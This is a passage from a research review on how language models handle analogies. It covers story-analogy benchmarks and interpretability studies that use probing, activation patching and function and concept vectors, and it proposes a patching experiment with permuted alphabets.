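Webb and colleagues attribute the failures with permuted alphabets to difficulty with counting. Counting can't explain the models' mistakes on story analogies, where they only choose between stories and don't have to produce a long string without error. Difficulty with a different side task, such as comparing two long candidates without favouring the first, could reasonably explain the order effect. It would not explain a preference for the story that merely looks more like the source, because ignoring superficial likeness in favour of shared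 causes is what a far analogy is supposed to test.

### A larger set of stories

Zhivar Sourati and colleagues built a much larger test, *ARN* (Analogical Reasoning on Narratives, 2023). It has 1,096 problems, each with a source story, an analogous story and a distractor. Online workers wrote the stories to illustrate proverbs, and two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. In one story of an analogous pair, someone recalls the hardships of starting a business and doesn't regret them. In the other, a young presenter in a village becomes stronger with every obstacle. Some distractors resemble the source in their characters, setting or goals but have a different message.

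GPT-4 had the best average accuracy of the models that *ARN* tested, but it scored below chance on far analogies when it was given no solved examples. A model that failed to see the analogy and guessed would be right about half the time, so GPT-4 must have tended to prefer the distractor. The obvious reason is the distractor's surface similarity to the original story. This result is stronger evidence of reliance on surface similarity than the rewording of 18 stories could provide. Giving the models solved examples with written reasoning improved their accuracy on far analogies but lowered it on near ones. People still did better than the models, especially on far analogies.

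These results are several years old, and the test has weaknesses. Sharing a proverb is a looser relation than sharing a causal structure, so a story could have the right message but a different chain of events. The writing is also uneven. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) kept only 872 of the 1,315 stories after filtering them for grammar.

In *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to help models find analogies between stories whose surface details differ. Their system uses a language model to divide a story into events and describe each one more abstractly. For example, "Johnny had too many projects" becomes "tasks workload" and, more abstractly still, "struggle". A separate procedure then matches the descriptions between stories, so that Johnny's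 workload can correspond to the end of a relationship in another story. Adding these descriptions consistently improved the system's performance, and it did as well as or better than language models that judged the stories directly. This suggests that part of the difficulty is choosing how to describe the events, much like the re-representation that Webb and colleagues emphasize in letter strings.

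### Newer models

Inani and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on the same 18 far analogies. They ran each problem 100 times, with the correct story first in half of the runs, and allowed only two answers. In a second condition, the model first wrote hints about the stories and then received those hints with the problem.

| | Plain prompt | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85% | not tested |
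| Llama 3.1 70B | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 75% |

The two larger models were about as accurate as the UCLA students even without hints. Balancing the answer order keeps a position bias from shifting the average but doesn't remove the bias. The 1,800 runs for each condition come from only 18 stories, so they measure the models' performance on these stories very precisely but are much weaker evidence about other stories.

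The improvement with hints is harder to interpret. Inani and colleagues' template for this step always makes Story A the correct candidate. If they used it unchanged, any preference for the first story could have affected the hints. Their sample hint also largely solves the problem by explaining that revenge for an injustice drives the source story and Story A but not Story B.

The larger models matched people's average accuracy but did not have trouble with the same stories. Only GPT-4o mini with the plain prompt showed a statistically significant correlation with people's accuracy across the 18 problems (r = 0.53, P = 0.025). Because there were eight combinations of model and prompt, one correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

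*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* treats it as an open question whether language models prefer connected systems of relations, such as causal chains, to isolated matches. It also states that there is no systematic assessment of newer systems such as GPT-5.2 on analogy and metaphor. McGovern and colleagues provide at least part of such an assessment for stories.

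*ARN*'s original format, with one analogous story and one distractor, was "trivially solvable" in preliminary tests, so the researchers made it harder by giving each model a source story and 20 candidates in random order. The model had to score every candidate from 0 to 10 and explain its top three choices. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored a true analogy above a false one about 89 per cent of the time. Two small Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, did so 49 and 45 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

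This is a large improvement on GPT-4's results in 2023, and it fits the prediction that larger models would get better at story analogies. Both of the stronger models already have successors. The candidates included both near and far analogies, and McGovern and colleagues don't report separate scores for them, so the score on far analogies with lookalike distractors could be lower than 89 per cent. They also didn't test people on the new format, and the stories had been public for years before these models appeared. A stricter test would use newly written stories, pair each far analogy with a distractor that resembles the source story, and show the two candidates in both orders.

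## Evidence from inside the models

A model can solve an ordinary successor problem by applying a general rule or by recalling which letter follows which, so even a perfect score doesn't reveal which method it used. A low score with a permuted alphabet is also ambiguous, because several different faults could produce it.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks to complete patterns. Each problem showed three arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new tokens, and the network had to supply the third. In some training sets any token could play either role, but in others each token appeared only as A or only as B, so a network could recognize the pattern from the third token alone. All the networks were close to perfect on new problems of the kind they had trained on, so their accuracy did not show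 whether they were comparing tokens.

Li and Webb then altered the networks' internal activity at the third token, replacing the average activity for role A with the average for role B, or the reverse. A network that relies on abstract roles should answer as if it had seen the opposite pattern. The networks did this 98 per cent of the time when tokens could play either role, and almost never when every token had a fixed role.

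The ordinary alphabet is like the training set with fixed roles, since the letter after a is always b. Training on that order alone would do little to make a model learn a general rule for finding the next item. But language models are also trained on weekdays, months, numbers and many other lists, and Li and Webb found that variety helps. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, their swap worked 5 per cent of the time after training on two patterns and 95 per cent after training on ten.

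Another test of the networks was much like a permuted alphabet, with tokens taking the opposite roles from those they had in training. Networks trained with a small vocabulary and fixed roles failed, but those trained with a larger vocabulary did well even when every token's role had been fixed. Training on fixed roles therefore doesn't always prevent a network from learning the rule.

### What an abstract successor would look like

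Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, define an abstract representation as one that stays the same when the surface of the problem changes:

f(t(x)) = f(x) for every t in T

Here x is a prompt that illustrates a concept, f(x) is the model's internal representation of the concept, and T is a set of changes that leave the concept intact, such as translating the prompt into French. For "successor", T must include changing the alphabet. In Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet, w comes after k, so k → w should produce the same representation as c → d in the ordinary alphabet. k → l should produce a different representation, because l comes before k in the shuffled alphabet.

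The second requirement is that the model uses this representation, since it could have one and never use it. If researchers replace the model's representation of "next" with its representation of "previous", its answer should change from the letter after to the letter before, in both the permuted and the ordinary alphabet.

Language models process text in a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The numbers that these parts produce are called activations. In probing, researchers train a simple classifier to recognize some property of the input from the activations. If the classifier works on new examples, the activations contain information that correlates with that property. But the model may not use this information, and the classifier may have learned to detect something else that correlates with the property. A good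 probe for "successor" would be trained on problems in the ordinary alphabet and then tested on whether it recognizes the relation in a permuted one.

Activation patching tests whether a part of the model affects the answer. Researchers run the model on one prompt, save an activation, and insert it while the model processes another prompt. In an example from Opiełka and colleagues, the first prompt is "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?" and the second is "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?", where the word pairs have no consistent relation. If inserting one head's activation from the first prompt makes "Dirty" more likely in the second, that head influences the answer. This doesn't show that the head represents "opposite", since a head that made common English adjectives more likely in general could have a similar effect.

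In 2024, Eric Todd and colleagues used patching to find function vectors. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the attention heads that most affect a model's answers when it learns a task from examples in the prompt. According to Opiełka and colleagues, adding the antonym vector while a model processes a prompt containing only "fast:" leads it to answer "slow". The vector can therefore make the model perform the task without any examples, but it could still depend on the kind of prompt it came from.

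### Finding a relation and carrying it over

Patching can also help locate a failure. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how three open models complete analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They excluded analogies if the model lacked the necessary facts or could give the answer without the first pair. They then compared 500 analogies that each model solved with 500 that it got wrong.

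Lee and colleagues first blocked the flow of information from individual words to the end of the prompt. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers clearly lowered accuracy. They then inserted the activations for these words into other prompts that led the model to describe the words in ordinary language. Facts about the people and books appeared whether or not the model had solved the analogy, but the relation "author of" appeared much less often when the model had failed.

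The researchers next tried to correct the model's wrong answers. First they replaced the opening pair with a pair that had the same relation, taken from an analogy the model had solved. Where the model still failed, they copied the activation for the second item, such as "Jane Austen", to the word "as", which links the two halves of the analogy.

| | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
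| Errors fixed by a new first pair | 38.4% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| Remaining errors fixed by patching | 38.1% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| Errors fixed by either repair | 61.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that these models have as much trouble applying a relation as finding it. They contrast this with people, who mainly have trouble finding the relation and can apply it fairly easily once they have it. The patching results support their conclusion, but probably overstate how many errors patching can fix, because they tried many combinations of layers and reported the best one for each model. The repairs also covered only three relations, "author of", "composer of" and "official language of".

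These failures don't fit neatly into the dispute over counting. The models could name the author of *1984*, so this was not an ordinary lookup failure. In the cases that patching repaired, the information they needed was present at the end of the first pair but had not reached the second in a usable form. Something similar could happen with a permuted alphabet. A model might identify k → w as a move to the next letter, and be able to name the letter after a, but get the analogy wrong because it fails to connect the two. That would be hard to excuse as a failure at a side task, because carrying a relation from source to target is the central step in an analogy.

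Lee and colleagues did not use letter strings, though, and their analogies rely on facts learned in training. A model may have stored the answer to "who wrote *1984*?", but it has to use the prompt to work out which letter follows "a" in a new alphabet.

### Probes for story analogies

In the same paper, Lee and colleagues probed models that had to choose between an analogous story and a distractor that shared many nouns with the source story. They counted a problem as solved only if the model chose correctly with the candidates in both orders. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct solved 197 of 360, or 55 per cent, where random choices would solve about a quarter. A probe of the model's activations distinguished pairs of analogous stories from pairs with a distractor 82.9 per cent of the time, averaged over layers 20 to 30.

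The probe's score is weaker evidence of analogy than it seems. The distractors share nouns with the source and the analogous stories mostly don't, so a classifier could do well by treating a lack of shared nouns as a sign of analogy, without any information about the stories' structure. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the word overlap would show how much the probe detects beyond that overlap.

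Lee and colleagues' other measure avoids this problem. For each token in one story, they found the token in the other story with the most similar activation. They counted the pairs in which each token was the other's best match, and divided by the number of tokens in the shorter story. In one analogous pair, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When the model answered correctly, the source aligned better with the analogous story than with the distractor, most clearly in the middle layers. When it answered wrongly, the distractor aligned better in most layers. Shared nouns should favour the distractor, so they can't explain why the analogous story aligned better in the problems the model solved. But Lee and colleagues didn't alter the alignment to see whether the answer changed. Some stories may be easier to match, which would improve both the alignment and the answer.

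In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern and colleagues found that probes revealed much more ability than prompting did on their second task, which was to find parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as the Latin for "health might be wounded" and "life might die". They did not find a similarly large gap for stories. The table gives mean average precision, which is 1 when a model ranks every true match above all the other candidates.

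| | Small Llama 3 models, probed | Small Llama 3 models, prompted | GPT-5.2, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Latin sermons | 0.93 | 0.17–0.18 | 0.90 |

Even for the sermons, the gap between the probe and the prompted models may have little to do with hidden knowledge. Parallel phrases usually occur close together, and a method that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98, better than the probe. The probe used activations produced from the whole sermon, which can carry information about position. The prompted models were given the candidates in random order, so they lacked this clue.

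For stories, probing gave no sign that the small models recognized analogies they couldn't report. It is hard to tell whether the probe found anything useful, because its score of 0.35 was close to the 0.32 from comparing activations without training a classifier. The score also means little unless we know what share of the candidates were true analogies, and McGovern and colleagues' description of the probing method gives those numbers only as the placeholders "X" and "Y". GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did far better when prompted, but outside researchers can't probe them because their developers don't publish the weights.

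### Variables that can stand for any token

The most direct internal evidence for abstract reasoning comes from work that Taylor Webb co-wrote. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3 70B on the ABA and ABB patterns that Li and Webb later used. Each prompt contained two complete examples and a third for the model to finish, all made of randomly chosen tokens:

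iac ilege iac
ptest yi ptest
ks ixe ?

The model gave the right answer, here ks, 95 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues propose that it does so in three stages:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the tokens within each example. The third token matches the first, so they represent it as an instance of A.
2. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the earlier examples to predict that another A should come next.
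3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the token that plays the role of A in the unfinished example, which is ks.

To test the first stage, Yang and colleagues paired prompts in which the same token played different roles. The last token is an A in "iac ilege iac" and a B in "ilege iac iac". Copying the heads' activations from one prompt to the other shifted the model from ks towards ixe, as expected if the heads represent the token's role. The copying should have changed nothing if they represented only the token. Switching off the most important heads of any one type quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Yang and colleagues had to switch off almost all of the least important heads in the same layers to get that effect.

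This is good evidence that the model didn't just reproduce familiar sequences. The web contains no standard continuation for "ks ixe", and the activations that affected the answer followed the token's role. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the variables weren't perfectly abstract, because the activations also kept some information about the particular tokens. They suggest this might explain why models reason better about some content than other content.

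However, the patterns in this task depend only on whether two tokens are the same, not on their order. Models also handled this kind of rule well when Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits in matrices with symbols. Variables for "same as the first item" could explain those results, but a model would still need some way to find the next item in a new list.

In an extended version of the paper, Yang and colleagues studied 13 models from four families and added letter-string and word analogies. They found robust evidence for the three stages in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, but less clear evidence in GPT-2. In their conference slides, they add that different tasks may use different heads, but they don't mention a permuted alphabet. If the letters were in their usual order, a model could have represented the roles in the source abstractly and still relied on memorized neighbours to find the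 next letter.

### A vector for "antonym" but not for "next"

Opiełka and colleagues tested permuted alphabets. They first looked for attention heads in Llama 3.1 whose activations were more alike when prompts shared a concept than when they didn't, whatever the format. They then summed the outputs of the three best heads to form what they call a concept vector.

Concept vectors carried over well between formats for verbal concepts, such as "antonym" and "category". Vectors for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.8 between prompts in different languages, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The similarity between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts was 0.7. In the best attention head, the similarity of activations had a correlation of 0.75 with whether prompts shared a concept.

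For "previous" and "next", no head reached a correlation above 0.16. The prompts for these concepts included familiar lists, such as the days of the week, and rows of letters or words in which the model had to pick the item before or after an asterisk. The 70-billion-parameter model answered 98 per cent of the list questions correctly and 62 per cent of the row questions. It could evidently find the next item even though this method detected no shared representation of "next". But the test was demanding, because the item after an asterisk and the day after Monday are quite different kinds of "next".

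Opiełka and colleagues then took prompts from Lewis and Mitchell's letter-string problems, with 20 prompts for each alphabet.

| | Ordinary | 2 letters moved | 5 moved | 10 moved | 20 moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 35% | 10% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 15% |

The concept vectors clustered by task, with the vectors for letter strings separate from those for familiar lists and the rows with an asterisk. If the model had a shared representation of "next", the vectors from all these tasks should have been similar. If letter strings drew on the same stored lists as questions such as Monday → Tuesday, their vectors should have become gradually less similar to those for familiar lists as more letters moved. Opiełka and colleagues found neither pattern and concluded that the model's representations of these tasks depend heavily on context.

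This result is only weak evidence against an abstract successor in Llama 3.1. The model solved seven of the 20 problems in the ordinary alphabet and none in the two most disordered alphabets, which left few correct answers whose representations could be compared. Its accuracy on "previous" problems was close to zero, and Opiełka and colleagues left those out. A wrong answer doesn't rule out a correct representation, since some concept vectors for words were right when the answer was wrong. But the vectors for letter strings came from heads chosen for their performance on words, and those may not be the heads that represent order. The method also detects only linear representations, and Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that the model might encode "next" in some other way.

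A follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), compared function vectors and concept vectors in four Llama and Qwen models. The attention heads behind the two kinds of vector hardly overlapped. In each model, the top five heads for function vectors included none of the top five for concept vectors.

In one experiment, Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of English words translated into French, and ended with "salty". The model gave a 49 per cent probability to the beginning of the French translation and 2 per cent to "sweet". The researchers then added a vector for "antonym", taken from prompts in three different formats. The table shows which token's probability rose most, and by how many percentage points.

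| Where the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English antonyms | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French antonyms | "su", which begins the French for "sweet", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector encoded the format as well as the concept, while the concept vector pushed the model towards the same English word each time. Across all concepts and models, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. A strong effect on the answer is therefore not evidence that a representation is abstract, and an abstract representation may have only a modest effect.

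Yang and colleagues found that their symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors (r = 0.82), and function vectors depend on format. This is compatible with the heads being symbolic, because a representation can stay the same when different tokens fill a pattern and still change with the prompt's format. A representation could also stay the same across formats but change with the alphabet, so we need evidence from permuted alphabets specifically.

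### An experiment on lookup and rule

Very little of the internal evidence involves an unfamiliar order.

| Study | Problems | Permuted or symbol alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | word pairs and stories | no |
| McGovern and colleagues | stories and Latin sermons | no |
| Yang and colleagues | ABA and ABB patterns, letter strings, word analogies | none mentioned in the slides |
| Li and Webb | ABA and ABB patterns, links between entities and attributes | no |
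| Opiełka and colleagues, 2025 | words, lists, letter strings | four permuted alphabets and one of symbols |
| Opiełka and colleagues, 2026 | seven relations between words, without "next" or "previous" | no |

The one study that used new alphabets compared representations of "next" in different tasks but didn't patch a representation from one alphabet into another. So nobody has shown whether a successor rule from the ordinary alphabet can control a model's answer in a new one.

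Researchers could test this with single letters. In Hodel and West's alphabet, q comes before a and h comes after it. Suppose one prompt gives this alphabet, shows k → l and asks what a becomes. The right answer is q, because l comes before k in this alphabet. A second prompt uses the ordinary alphabet, shows m → n and asks what s becomes, so the right answer is t. Researchers would take the activations that represent the relation in the second prompt and insert them into the first.

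| Answer after patching | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| h | the model has a "next" that works in both alphabets |
| b | its "next" is tied to the ordinary alphabet |
| t | the patch copied the other prompt's answer instead of its rule |
| q | the patch had no effect |

The last outcome would be informative only if the same kind of patch worked within one alphabet, so researchers should first check that patching in a "next" from another problem in the permuted alphabet changes the answer from q to h.

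To explain a model's errors, researchers could then take problems it gets wrong, such as k → w with a as the target, and try two repairs. One would insert the relation from a successor problem that the model solved in the ordinary alphabet. The other would help with the lookup by inserting activations for the letter a from prompts that ask directly about its neighbours. These activations should be averaged over questions about the letter before and the letter after, so that the patch doesn't simply supply the answer, h.

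If only the first repair works, the model probably failed to work out the relation from the source. If only the second works, it probably worked out the relation but couldn't find the letter, as Webb and colleagues' defence requires. If the repairs work only together, the model had trouble with both steps. If they fail even together, the model may have had trouble connecting the relation to the target, as in many of the errors that Lee and colleagues studied. To check the second repair, researchers should also apply it when the source is k → l. The answer should then be q, and an answer of h would mean that the patch had supplied a letter rather than helped the model find one.

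The experiment needs a model with public weights that solves most of the problems in the ordinary alphabet and at least some in the permuted one. Llama 3.1 70B solved seven of 20 problems in the ordinary alphabet, which is too few.
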